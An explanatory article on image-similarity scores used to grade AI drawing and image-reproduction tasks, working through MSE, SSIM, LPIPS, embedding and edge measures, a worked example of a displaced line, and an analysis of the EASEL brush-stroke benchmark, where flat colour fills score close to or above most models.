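# Image-similarity scores for AI drawing and image-reproduction tasks

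## How an AI's copy of an image is scored

An image-similarity score measures how closely one picture matches another. Engineers have long used such scores to judge compressed, blurred or noisy copies of photographs. Artificial intelligence researchers now also use them to grade reproduction tasks, in which an AI system receives a reference image and has to recreate it with some tool. The tool may be a brush that the system moves stroke by stroke, a plotting library, the code behind a web page, or a drawing language such as SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes an image as shapes, paths and text. Researchers report the score as a result on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, or use it as the reward that reinforcement learning trains the system to increase.

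The meaning of a high score depends on how the score is calculated. Most of these scores take a few lines of arithmetic, and that arithmetic explains many of the odd results researchers have since found.

### From reference image to one number

In a reproduction task, the system takes a reference image and outputs either a list of strokes or a piece of code. A program renders that output, turning the instructions into a grid of pixels. A second program then compares the rendering with the reference image and returns a numerical score.

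*Paint What You See* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EASEL, a benchmark that applies the loop to painting. The model receives the reference image and the current canvas, and returns thirteen numbers that set the path, width, opacity and colour of one brush stroke. The renderer adds the stroke, the model receives the new canvas, and this repeats until the stroke budget runs out. *1D-Bench* (2026) applies the same loop to web interfaces. Its software builds the model's project, takes a screenshot and compares it with the reference image. When a model gets several rounds to improve its page, only the last is scored.

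The code a model writes can fail to render, and papers score these failures differently. *1D-Bench* averages similarity over only the projects that rendered and reports the success rate separately. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for figures, counts every failed render as a zero. If a model's code renders 60 times out of 100, with an average similarity of 0.90 for those renders, the model scores 0.90 under the first method and 0.54 under the second.

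This procedure runs without human judges, which matters most in training, where many thousands of attempts may each need a score. Liu and colleagues also point out that any unlabeled picture can serve as a reference image, so a benchmark of this kind is easy to enlarge.

The other reason to compare rendered pictures rather than code is that many different programs can correctly draw the same picture. An SVG file can draw a black vertical bar as a thick stroke, a filled rectangle, or two thinner bars side by side, and a line-by-line comparison with a reference file would mark two of the three wrong. *From Pixel to Coding* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing figures, gives this as the reason no single comparison with a reference program can describe the quality of the code.

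Many programs can produce the same picture, so the picture alone is not enough to identify the one that produced it. According to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), no score that compares a rendering with its reference image measures the code's structure or maintainability. The survey also finds that results from different papers can rarely be compared, because each research community measures something different.

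### Counting errors pixel by pixel: MSE and PSNR

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. To obtain the mean squared error (MSE), one subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values at position i in the reference image and in the rendering, and N is the number of values. Identical images have an MSE of zero. Many papers convert the result to decibels and report the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

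PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 1 or 255 depending on how the file stores brightness. A higher PSNR is better. PSNR falls whenever MSE rises, so the two always rank a set of copies in the same order and have the same flaws. Some benchmarks use the mean absolute error, which doesn't square the differences and so gives less weight to a few badly wrong pixels. *Figma2Code* (2026), a benchmark for turning design mock-ups into interface code, reports mean absolute error as its measure of pixel fidelity, meaning how closely the colours match at each position.

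MSE comes from statistics, where Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced it. Engineers interpret it as the energy of an error signal, such as the noise that a transmission line adds. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, write that it had dominated signal processing for more than fifty years because it is quick to compute, has a clear physical meaning and is easy to minimise. They also point out that using MSE assumes that neither the arrangement of the pixels nor the sign of an error matters. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way, for example, leaves the score unchanged. In one demonstration, they brightened every pixel of a photograph by a constant amount, then made a second copy by randomly adding or subtracting that amount at each pixel. Both copies have an MSE of 400 (for pixel values from 0 to 255), though the first is only lighter and the second is covered in grain.

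A well-known demonstration uses a portrait of Einstein. A brighter copy, a noisy copy, a heavily compressed copy and a blurred copy all have a mean squared error (MSE) of about 309, although they obviously differ greatly in quality. Moving the portrait slightly to one side, which a viewer would hardly notice, raises the MSE to about 870. This sensitivity to small shifts is a much bigger problem for drawings made of thin lines than for photographs, as the worked example below shows.

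### SSIM: patterns inside a small window

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, had already proposed an alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM). They assumed that human vision has adapted to extract the structure of scenes, and that lost detail therefore bothers viewers more than a change in lighting. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images separately.

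The computation moves a window of 11 by 11 pixels over both images together. Pixels near the centre of the window weigh more than those at its rim, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. At each position the program works out the mean brightness of the two patches (μ₁ and μ₂), their variances (σ₁² and σ₂²) and their covariance (σ₁₂), which is positive when the patches get lighter and darker in the same places. From these it forms a luminance term, a contrast term and a structure term:

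l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The constants keep the divisions stable where a patch is nearly flat or nearly black. Wang and colleagues set C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2, and call the first two settings somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying the terms gives the usual formula:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

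The score for the whole image is the average of the scores at all window positions. It equals 1 only when the two images are identical. The score for a single window can fall below zero when a light area in one image lines up with a dark area in the other.

Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on 29 photographs, which they compressed with JPEG and JPEG2000 at various strengths to make 344 damaged copies. Groups of 13 to 25 viewers rated each copy, and SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR and two other indices on every criterion used. The researchers also altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, giving every copy an MSE of 210. The brightened copy scored 0.990 on SSIM and the copy with stretched contrast 0.917, while the blurred copy scored 0.705 and the compressed one 0.695. So SSIM changes little when the lighting changes and drops when fine detail disappears, as its designers intended.

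SSIM also drops when an image has only shifted slightly. In the Einstein series, the sideways shift lowers SSIM to about 0.40, below the blurred portrait (0.64) and the heavily compressed one (0.58). Wang and Bovik concede that this contradicts their philosophy, because moving a picture leaves the objects in it intact. They recommend a variant that works on wavelet coefficients, on which the shifted portrait scores 0.93. However, *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, points out that a game designer usually wants geometry exactly where the design puts it. Scores for reproduction tasks face the same problem, since a shift that is trivial for a web page's margin may be an error for a data point on a chart.

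*Understanding SSIM* also warns about colour and very dark images. People often convert colour images to grey before applying SSIM, as the index's own website recommends, so two colours that turn into the same grey count as the same. The paper's examples include pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99. The luminance term is very sensitive near black. By the formula, a black image scores roughly 0.62 against one with a brightness of 2 out of 255, though hardly anyone could tell them apart. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares commonly used versions of SSIM and finds that their designs differ, so two papers that both report SSIM may not have computed the same quantity.

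Wang and colleagues define structural information as the attributes that represent the structure of objects in a scene, apart from average brightness and contrast. The SSIM formula computes something narrower. With C₃ at zero, its structure term is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two patches of 121 pixels. It does not identify shapes, groups, labels or data values, or relations between things more than a few pixels apart. *Understanding SSIM* goes further and reports no scientific support for a link between this coefficient and the structure that people perceive. In what follows, "structure" without qualification means the parts of an image and their relations, and SSIM's structure term is called a local correlation.

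### LPIPS: distance inside a neural network

By the late 2010s, researchers had noticed that the internal responses of networks trained to recognise objects match human impressions of similarity fairly well. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) turned this observation into a measure called learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

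"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" is based on 484,000 human judgments. In the main test, a person looked at a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph next to two damaged versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Some of the damage came from noise, blur, compression, colour changes and warping, and the rest came from neural networks. The test set also included the output of programs for sharpening, colouring and interpolating images.

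To compute LPIPS, one feeds both images through a recognition network and records the activations at several layers. At every position in a layer the activations form a list of numbers, one for each channel, and the program scales that list to length one. It subtracts the two lists, multiplies each channel by a weight, squares the result and adds up, then averages over positions and sums over layers:

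LPIPS = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) Σₚ ‖wₖ ⊙ (aₖₚ − bₖₚ)‖²

Here k runs over layers and p over the Nₖ positions in layer k, a and b are the scaled activations for the two images, and the weights w are learned from the human judgments. The recognition network stays fixed, so with the network VGG there are only 1,472 weights to learn. Lower values mean greater similarity.

Three recognition networks, before any tuning on the new data, scored between 67.0% and 68.9% agreement with people's pooled choices, compared with 63.1% for SSIM and 63.2% for plain pixel distance. Random guessing would score 50%, and even a human scores only 73.9%, because people disagree with one another. SSIM therefore had no advantage on this data over the pixel error it was meant to replace. Zhang and colleagues relate this to the warping in their data, since SSIM was not designed for geometric distortion.

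LPIPS rises more sharply with blur than older measures do, and a small shift usually affects it less than it affects MSE, because units in the deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image. Its limits follow from the human judgments behind it. Zhang and colleagues had people judge patches of photographs about the size of a desktop icon, partly to keep high-level meaning out of the judgments, so the data doesn't cover questions such as whether a chart label names the right bar. *From Pixel to Coding* still uses LPIPS as an image measure, and *1D-Bench* makes it the main part of a composite score that also includes SSIM and some cues about text and layout.

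### Embedding similarity: one vector for each image

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, with which a network summarises an entire image. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The score compares summaries of the images, so it does not match positions, and what counts as similar depends on how the network learned to summarise.

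The two commonly used families of networks are CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions, and DINO, which was trained on pictures without captions or labels. *Figma2Code* uses the second version of DINO, arguing that training on captions favours coarse meaning and makes CLIP less responsive to fine differences in layout. *TriGeoBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry figures that models must redraw in TikZ (a language for figures in LaTeX documents), reports both scores, treating CLIP as a measure of meaning and DINO as more responsive to layout and geometry. These descriptions are reasonable expectations given how the networks were trained, but they don't measure how far a score falls when, say, a triangle's right angle moves to another corner.

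Fu, Tamir and colleagues argue in *DreamSim* (2023) that SSIM and LPIPS work on pixels and patches and miss differences in layout, pose and content. They built DreamSim to measure similarity at a level between patches and captions. They used an image generator to make sets of related pictures from short prompts, each naming a category from well-known collections of everyday objects, animals, flowers and food. People then chose which of two variants looked more like a reference image, and the team kept 20,000 sets on which different people agreed. After the team tuned large vision networks on these choices, the resulting measure predicted the human answer 96.16% of the time. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) defines DreamSim's distance as one minus the cosine of two embeddings, so papers that report a similarity subtract this distance from one.

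DreamSim's 96% is its accuracy on image sets that the team had filtered for agreement among human judges, so it cannot be compared directly with LPIPS's 69%. Fu and colleagues also found that DreamSim depends heavily on foreground objects and subject matter, though colour and layout still affect it. A change of subject therefore lowers the score sharply, while small print, a slightly wrong angle or a misplaced tick mark on an axis has little effect. None of the human judgments used to build DreamSim involved charts or diagrams.

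*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* computes its reward with a single network, an encoder from a system for generating TikZ code, and uses DINO, DreamSim and a CLIP score only for evaluation. The researchers can therefore check whether a gain in the reward also appears on measures that were not used in training. But all four measures compare overall appearance, so they could all miss the same error.

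### Edge IoU: do the outlines coincide?

Some benchmarks add a measure aimed at outlines. An edge detector marks the pixels where brightness changes abruptly, which yields a set of edge pixels for each image, E₁ and E₂. The score is their intersection over union:

edge IoU = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The edge score runs from 0, for no shared edge pixels, to 1, for a perfect match. Liu and colleagues include it in their composite score for EASEL to represent boundaries, alongside SSIM and a measure of colour error. Its main advantage is that a flat fill of any colour scores zero, because it has no edges. It doesn't measure whether the fill colour is right, since a red disc and a blue disc on white can have the same edges. The plain version also has no tolerance for errors in position. An outline that runs parallel to the correct one a few pixels away may share no pixels with it, so a careful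 drawing that sits too far to the left can score the same as an empty canvas.

### A line two pixels out of place

A small example shows how an honest mistake scores under these definitions. A white canvas of 100 by 100 pixels has a black vertical line in the middle, 2 pixels wide and 80 long. White counts as 1 and black as 0. The line covers 160 of the canvas's 10,000 pixels.

Suppose that the system draws nothing. The 160 pixels of the missing line are each wrong by 1, and the rest are right:

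MSE = 160 / 10,000 = 0.016, and PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / 0.016) ≈ 18.0 dB

Now suppose that it draws the line correctly in every respect except that it stands 2 pixels too far to the right. The 160 pixels where the line should be are white, and 160 pixels next to them are black when they should be white:

MSE = 320 / 10,000 = 0.032, and PSNR ≈ 15.0 dB

A blank page has half the mean squared error (MSE) of a copy whose line has the right shape, length, thickness and colour but is 2 or more pixels out of place, because MSE counts a misplaced line twice, once where it is missing and once where it shouldn't be. If the line is only one pixel off, half of it still overlaps the original, and the error is 0.016, the same as the blank page's. The error is the same whether the line is 2 pixels off or 40, so when a system learns from MSE, moving its line closer doesn't reduce the error until the two lines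 begin to overlap.

SSIM might have been expected to help, since it compares neighbourhoods. The original program uses only windows that fit entirely inside the image, and an 11-pixel window fits in 90 positions across and 90 down, 8,100 in all. The line touches a window in 12 of the 90 horizontal positions. It runs from the 11th row to the 90th, so it touches windows at every height, and 12 × 90 = 1,080 windows contain some of it. The other 7,020 contain only white. In those the blank page and the reference image are identical, and each scores exactly 1. They alone contribute

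7,020 / 8,100 ≈ 0.867

to the average. No window in which the blank page meets the line can score below zero, because the covariance with a flat patch is zero, so the blank page's SSIM must exceed 0.86. Adding up the remaining windows with the bell-curve weights gives about 0.885.

For the displaced line, the sum is about 0.84. Windows centred between the two lines have dark pixels on the left in one image and on the right in the other, so their covariance is negative and they score around −0.6. The table gives the results for several copies of the same drawing.

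| Copy of the line drawing | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Line 1 pixel to the side | 0.0160 | 18.0 dB | 0.91 |
| Blank white page | 0.0160 | 18.0 dB | 0.89 |
| Page filled with the mean colour | 0.0157 | 18.0 dB | 0.89 |
| Line 2 pixels to the side | 0.0320 | 15.0 dB | 0.84 |

SSIM does somewhat better than MSE here because it scores the line that is 1 pixel off above the blank page. When the line is 2 pixels off, SSIM, like MSE, scores the blank page higher. Edge IoU correctly gives the blank page 0, but it also gives 0 to a line 10 pixels out of place. LPIPS and the embedding scores need a trained network, so they cannot be calculated by hand.

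The 0.885 is a floor score, meaning the score of an output with no content. An SSIM of 0.90 on the same sparse diagram is only 0.015 higher, so it does not show that the copy is nearly perfect. A dense photograph has few empty windows and therefore a much lower floor, so an average over a mixed collection combines scores with different floors. Some designers of training rewards subtract the floor for this reason.

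### The best guess in a single colour

Apart from the exact copy, only one entry in the table beats the blank page on MSE: a page in a very slightly grey white. This is no accident of the example. Fill a whole canvas with one value c and compare it with a reference image whose pixels have mean μ and variance σ². Write each difference xᵢ − c as (xᵢ − μ) + (μ − c), then square and average. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and what remains is

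MSE = σ² + (μ − c)²

The first part does not depend on c, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when c = μ. So the best single-colour fill under MSE is the mean colour, and its error equals the image's variance. For colour images, this holds for the red, green and blue grids separately. In the line drawing, the mean is 0.984 and the variance is 0.984 × 0.016 ≈ 0.0157, as in the table.

A flat fill therefore sets a standard that real drawings have to beat, and the standard is stiffer than it looks. *Understanding SSIM* quotes an identity for any two images:

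MSE = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂ + (μ₁ − μ₂)²

If a copy has the same mean and variance σ² as the reference image, as any displaced but otherwise correct drawing does, the identity gives a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two images. This is smaller than σ² only when ρ exceeds one half. The line that is 1 pixel off has a correlation of about 0.49, so its error is slightly larger than σ².

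A system that is unsure of a line's position can reduce its error by drawing the line more faintly. If it fades its drawing towards the mean colour, keeping only a fraction f of the contrast, the error becomes σ²(1 + f² − 2fρ), which is lowest at f = ρ. With the line 1 pixel off, the best choice is therefore to draw it at about half strength, in mid-grey. This reduces the error to 0.0119, well below that of the blank page, though the reference image contains no grey. *SSIM against MSE*, an interactive teaching page, describes the same effect in programs that enlarge photographs. When a network cannot tell whether a region holds a sharp edge or a flat patch, it minimises MSE by outputting the average of the two, which is a blur.

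Under MSE, any system that cannot place its marks accurately can benefit from producing a pale, vague or uniform picture. Composites that contain a pixel term and SSIM share part of this weakness. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a canvas filled with the reference image's mean colour scored almost exactly the same as the best AI model.

### Pixels, appearance and structure

Two pictures can match in at least three senses, and a reproduction score usually measures one while its readers are thinking of another.

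Agreement in pixels means the same colours appear at the same positions. MSE and PSNR measure it directly, edge IoU measures it for outlines, and SSIM measures a looser form that allows the lighting to change but not the position of local patterns. Agreement in overall appearance means a person glancing at both pictures would find them alike. LPIPS and the embedding scores approximate it, with LPIPS closer to texture and the embedding scores closer to subject matter. Agreement in structure means both pictures have the same parts in the same relations: the same shapes and grouping, the same words attached to the same things, and the same data in a chart's bars.

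A copy can match the original in one respect, such as its pixels, data or editable structure, but not in another. Swapping the names under two bars of a chart leaves almost every pixel and the chart's overall look unchanged, but makes two data values wrong. Moving the entire chart 3 pixels to the right leaves the data intact but sharply raises MSE. An SVG logo made of three editable shapes may match, in every pixel, a version made of three hundred small patches traced from its outline, but only the first is practical for a designer who wants to recolour one letter. None of the measures defined above can detect this last difference, because they all start from the rendered image.

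Testing structure requires measures other than image similarity. The image-to-code survey describes measures that compare the tree of elements in the generated code with the tree in a reference program. *From Pixel to Coding* checks whether the code calls the plotting operations that the figure requires. It also has three vision-language models, which take in both images and text, grade each copy from 0 to 100 on chart type, layout, text, data and style. Code comparison and model grading each have a weakness that image similarity lacks. Code comparison gives lower scores to correct programs that use an unfamiliar approach, and the survey lists reproducibility as the weak point of model graders.

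## Painting with brush strokes: the EASEL benchmark

Liu and colleagues released the painting benchmark EASEL in August 2026 to measure what they call dexterous visual tool use, in which a model has to read fine detail in an image, turn it into exact tool settings, look at the result and correct it. Small position errors don't matter in most tests of AI agents, since a click anywhere on a button has the same effect, but a misplaced brush stroke stays on the canvas.

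### The task and its score

The benchmark has 110 reference images. A program drew 15 of them, at 64 by 64 pixels. The image generator GPT-image-2 produced the other 95, at 128 by 128 pixels: 40 arrangements of several objects, 15 abstract or cartoon pictures, and 40 natural images. The natural images are the hardest because of their textures and fine gradations of colour. A model gets 32 strokes for a program-drawn picture, 128 for a natural image and 96 for anything else.

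Six of the thirteen numbers in a stroke are coordinates. They fix the point P₀ where the stroke begins, the point P₂ where it ends, and a control point P₁ that bends the path between them. The brush follows the curve

B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2(1 − t)t P₁ + t²P₂

as t goes from 0 to 1. Four more numbers set the width and opacity of the brush at each end, and the last three set its colour. A single stroke can be a wide, faint wash or a thin, solid arc, but it can't turn a sharp corner.

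Two rules of the procedure affect the results a good deal. The model keeps no record of its earlier strokes between steps, and its only available move is a brush stroke. It cannot undo anything or declare the painting finished, so it has to keep painting until the budget runs out.

After every stroke, a program computes the similarity of the canvas to the reference image:

S = 0.5 · SSIM + 0.3 · (1 − RGB distance) + 0.2 · edge IoU

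RGB distance is the average absolute difference in colour, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect copy scores 1, but bad copies still score well above 0. For instance, a mid-grey canvas differs from any colour value by at most half the scale, so it gets at least 0.15 from the colour term whatever the reference image shows.

### Most models finish below the blank canvas

Liu and colleagues tested 25 models, six commercial and 19 open-weight. They also scored a blank white canvas, canvases filled with a single colour, and the output of a specialised painting program. The table compares these reference scores with those of selected models.

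| Painter or canvas | Final score |
|---|---|
| Painting program, 250 steps | 0.715 |
| Painting program, about the same number of strokes as the models | 0.665 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best model) | 0.535 |
| Fill with the reference image's mean colour | 0.534 |
| Fill with its most common colour | 0.531 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.472 |
| EASEL-9B (trained for this task) | 0.459 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.447 |
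| Blank white canvas | 0.446 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.426 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL (lowest) | 0.404 |

Every model starts from a blank white canvas, and 21 of the 25 finish with a lower score than the blank canvas itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finishes 0.001 above it. For six of the open models, including all four from Meta's Llama family, the best score reached at any point averages less than the blank canvas's 0.446. Their first strokes lower the score, and their later strokes don't recover the loss.

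A viewer would probably choose a clumsy apple over a white square as the better copy of an apple. But SSIM and colour distance both penalise a mark in the wrong place, as they did the displaced line in the worked example, and an empty canvas avoids that penalty.

The floor score also helps explain why the open models cluster between 0.40 and 0.45, with no clear relation between size and score, a pattern that Liu and colleagues report without explaining. Qwen3.5 scores 0.440 with 4 billion parameters and 0.433 with 27 billion. If these models mostly leave the canvas pale or spoil it slightly, their scores should cluster just under 0.446 regardless of how capable they are, as they do.

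### Where Gemini's points come from

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 25, beats the mean-colour fill by 0.001. Liu and colleagues point out that Gemini does capture some of the outlines, with an edge IoU of 0.053 against the fill's zero. Edge IoU has a weight of 0.2 in the overall score, so it adds about 0.011 to Gemini's total. The rest comes from SSIM and colour.

| Painter or canvas | Edge IoU | Points from edges (of 0.2) | Points from SSIM and colour (of 0.8) |
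|---|---|---|---|
| Blank white canvas | 0 | 0 | 0.446 |
| Mean-colour fill | 0 | 0 | 0.534 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.524 |
| Painting program, similar number of strokes | 0.281 | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Painting program, 250 steps | 0.563 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

The plain fill scores about 0.01 higher than Gemini on SSIM and colour, which make up four fifths of the score. Gemini ties it overall only because of the edge term, which has a weight of 0.20. If that weight were 0.15, with SSIM and colour sharing the rest in the same proportion as before, the fill would come first.

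It is also unclear how much of the 0.053 comes from outlines that Gemini meant to draw, because any strokes produce edges, and some will fall on the reference image's edges by chance. If two edge maps each mark a random tenth of the pixels, they share 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, so their IoU is 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.053. Simple drawings have fewer edge pixels than that, and Gemini probably does better than chance on them. A control that painted random strokes would show how much of the score is due to chance, but the anchors include only uniform fills and the painting program.

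The anchors are also averages over all 110 images, but the models' scores vary a lot by category. Gemini, for example, scores 0.598 on the program-drawn pictures and 0.472 on the natural images. It may well score comfortably above the fill in one category and below it in another.

### Improving, declining and standing still

EASEL records the score after every stroke. Liu and colleagues derive four measures from these scores: the score at half the budget, the average score over all steps, the best score at any step, and the gap between the best score and the final one. The gap shows how far the score falls when a model keeps painting after its best step.

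Gemini and the two Claude models improve quickly in the first 5% of their steps and then level off. Gemini scores 0.532 halfway through and 0.535 at the end. The other three commercial models, GPT-5.5, GLM-5V-Turbo and qwen3.5-plus, keep altering the canvas, and their scores fall. GPT-5.5 has the largest drop of all 25 models, 0.073, from a best score of 0.499 to a final score of 0.426. All six commercial models peak within the first tenth of the budget, or about a dozen strokes for a natural image.

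Five open models have a gap below 0.01 because they mostly repeat strokes, not because they recognise a good canvas and protect it. Between 82.3% and 92.4% of their strokes are exact repeats, so a budget of 96 strokes contains only 7 to 17 new ones. Once a repeated stroke has become opaque, painting it again changes neither the canvas nor the score. The five models finish between 0.430 and 0.442, slightly below the score of a blank canvas. Liu and colleagues therefore advise reading the gap together with the final score.

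The rules of the task may encourage this repetition. A model with no record of its earlier strokes receives almost the same input after a stroke that barely changed the canvas, so it is likely to repeat that stroke. The task also gives the model no way to stop, and repeating an opaque stroke is one of the few ways to leave the canvas unchanged.

Being unable to stop early in the copying task hurts GPT-5.5 most. It ranks third of the 25 on best score, behind Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7, but ties for 17th on final score. In EASEL's instruction tasks, where models can submit a drawing when they judge it complete, GPT-5.5 uses only 41.6% of its budget on average. Some of its decline in the copying task may therefore be due to the rule against stopping early, though a model that judged its canvas well could have avoided further changes by using fully transparent strokes.

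Ranking models by best score instead would introduce a different bias. The best score is the highest in a series, selected afterwards using the reference image, and a series that fluctuates has a higher peak than a steady one of the same average quality. Gemini's best score, 0.566, is 0.032 above the mean-colour fill's score, so at some point in a typical run its canvas is probably a slightly better copy than the fill by this measure.

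### Does the painting program rescue the scale?

Liu and colleagues use the painting program to show that 0.53 is not the highest achievable score. The program, from Huang, Heng and Zhou's *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is designed around the same thirteen-number stroke. It scores 0.665 with about as many strokes as the models get, and 0.715 in a 250-step run. Liu and colleagues conclude that the task is solvable and that the score still separates good paintings from poor ones far above the level of the models they tested.

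The program shows that copies made with brush strokes of this kind can score well above 0.53. The comparison is weaker evidence that scores between 0.40 and 0.54 mean what EASEL's designers want them to mean.

One reason is how the program learned to paint. Huang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on images of 128 by 128 pixels, the size of most of EASEL's. For photographs of everyday subjects they used 200,000 training images and about 40 hours on a single graphics processor. The reward at each step was the reduction in the measured difference L between canvas and reference image:

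r = Lₜ − Lₜ₊₁

They took L from a second network, which learned to distinguish a painting paired with its reference image from two identical copies of that image. Training on this reward even produced a lower pixel error on new images than training on the pixel error itself. The program at the top of EASEL's scale is therefore specialized for closing the gap between two images, and its high score confirms that such a specialized program does well on a measure of that gap. That score is not evidence that a general model that has risen from 0.43 to 0.46 has become better at reading a canvas and correcting it.

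The program also uses less feedback than the models do. It chooses five strokes each time it receives the canvas, so it paints a natural image with 130 strokes in 26 rounds, while a language model gets a new view after each of its 128 strokes. Huang and colleagues found that five strokes per round worked best and conjectured that fewer rounds of decisions help the program plan further ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' low scores to poor correction over many steps rather than to poor initial perception. But the program beats every model by at least 0.13 with about a fifth of the feedback, so the models may struggle as much with choosing good strokes as with correcting their work.

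The breakdown of the score is another problem for the defence. Going from the shorter runs to 250 steps raises the program's total by 0.050. Its points from edges rise by 0.056 while its points from SSIM and colour fall by 0.006, so the whole improvement comes from better outlines. Gemini gets only 0.011 from outlines, and no model ranks above it. Differences between the models must therefore come mostly from SSIM and colour, where a flat fill scores higher than all of them. The models do have room to score higher, but largely by drawing better outlines, which hardly affect their current ranking.

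When scores are rescaled so that the mean-colour fill gets 0 and the painting program with a similar number of strokes gets 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.01, Claude Opus 4.7 scores −0.47 and GPT-5.5 scores −0.82.

Liu and colleagues also used the program to generate training data. They had it paint 11,000 reference images, split the results into 440,000 examples of a canvas and the stroke that followed, and trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to predict the next stroke. Training raised the model's score from 0.432 to 0.459, and the resulting model, EASEL-9B, took third place among the 25. Examples drawn mainly from the first 50 strokes produced 0.024 of the gain, and adding examples from whole paintings produced the remaining 0.003. The model went from 0.014 below the blank canvas to 0.013 above it, but remained 0.075 below the mean-colour fill.

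### Drawing to an instruction

EASEL has a second, much smaller part with five tasks, in which the model is scored on whether it draws what a text instruction asks for. In two tasks, the model outlines an object in a picture, a circle in one and the left-hand apple in the other. In a third it writes "hello" on a blank canvas, and in the last two it traces a path through a maze.

The brush here is always dark blue, opaque and of medium width, so the model sets only the six coordinates. It can undo a stroke or submit the drawing early, and it sees its last three turns. In the mazes, the software rejects any stroke that hits a wall and reports the collision to the model, but still counts the stroke against the budget.

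Each task has its own score between 0 and 1. For the outlines it is the Dice coefficient, which compares the region A that the model enclosed with the correct region B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A vision-language model reads the handwriting, and the score is the share of letters it finds in the right position. The maze score is the fraction of the correct route that the tested model covered. Liu and colleagues report results for five models and leave out those that scored near zero on everything.

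| Model | Copying (final score) | Circle | Apple | "hello" | Simple maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.535 | 0.919 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.183 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.472 | 0.000 | 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.447 | 0.521 | 0.491 | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.047 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.722 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.426 | 0.785 | 0.761 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.031 |

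GPT-5.5 has the lowest copying score of the five models but is the only one to complete the simple maze, where Gemini covers less than a fifth of the route. GPT-5.5 also beats Claude Opus 4.7, which ranks second in copying, on all five instruction tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that precise copying and following instructions are partly separate abilities.

The stroke records support the view that GPT-5.5 corrects itself when it can. On the simple maze, it undid 25 strokes before submitting a perfect path. Claude Opus 4.7 undid 124 strokes on the outline and handwriting tasks, which had no walls, and kept deleting useful work. It scored zero on the circle because it repeatedly drew and undid strokes in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used undo, although 93% of its maze moves were invalid. The copying task could not reveal any of these habits because it has no undo.

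The outline scores also help to interpret Gemini's poor edge IoU. A circle with a radius of 20 pixels, drawn 2.5 pixels off centre, has a Dice coefficient of about 0.92, close to Gemini's 0.919. The thin edges of the two circles would hardly overlap except where they cross, so their edge IoU would be close to zero. A model can therefore place a shape to within a few pixels and get a high Dice coefficient but a very low edge IoU. For someone marking a region in a photograph, the Dice coefficient is more useful.

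The reversal between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could come from the difference in scoring, but the two parts of EASEL also differ in the available actions, the model's memory and the number of settings per stroke, and any of these could change the order. Each instruction task is also a single drawing, so the gap between 1.000 and 0.183 comes from one maze and might not appear on another of similar difficulty. All five models failed the harder maze.

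### What newer models do

The commercial models in EASEL's tables date from the first half of 2026, and successors soon followed. In July 2026 the company TryAI ran a similar experiment, described in *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026). It gave four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) a set of virtual coloured pencils and asked them to copy the Mona Lisa and Van Gogh's Starry Night. The models could smudge, erase, clear the page, look at their work and stop when they liked. TryAI scored each canvas by its SSIM to the painting.

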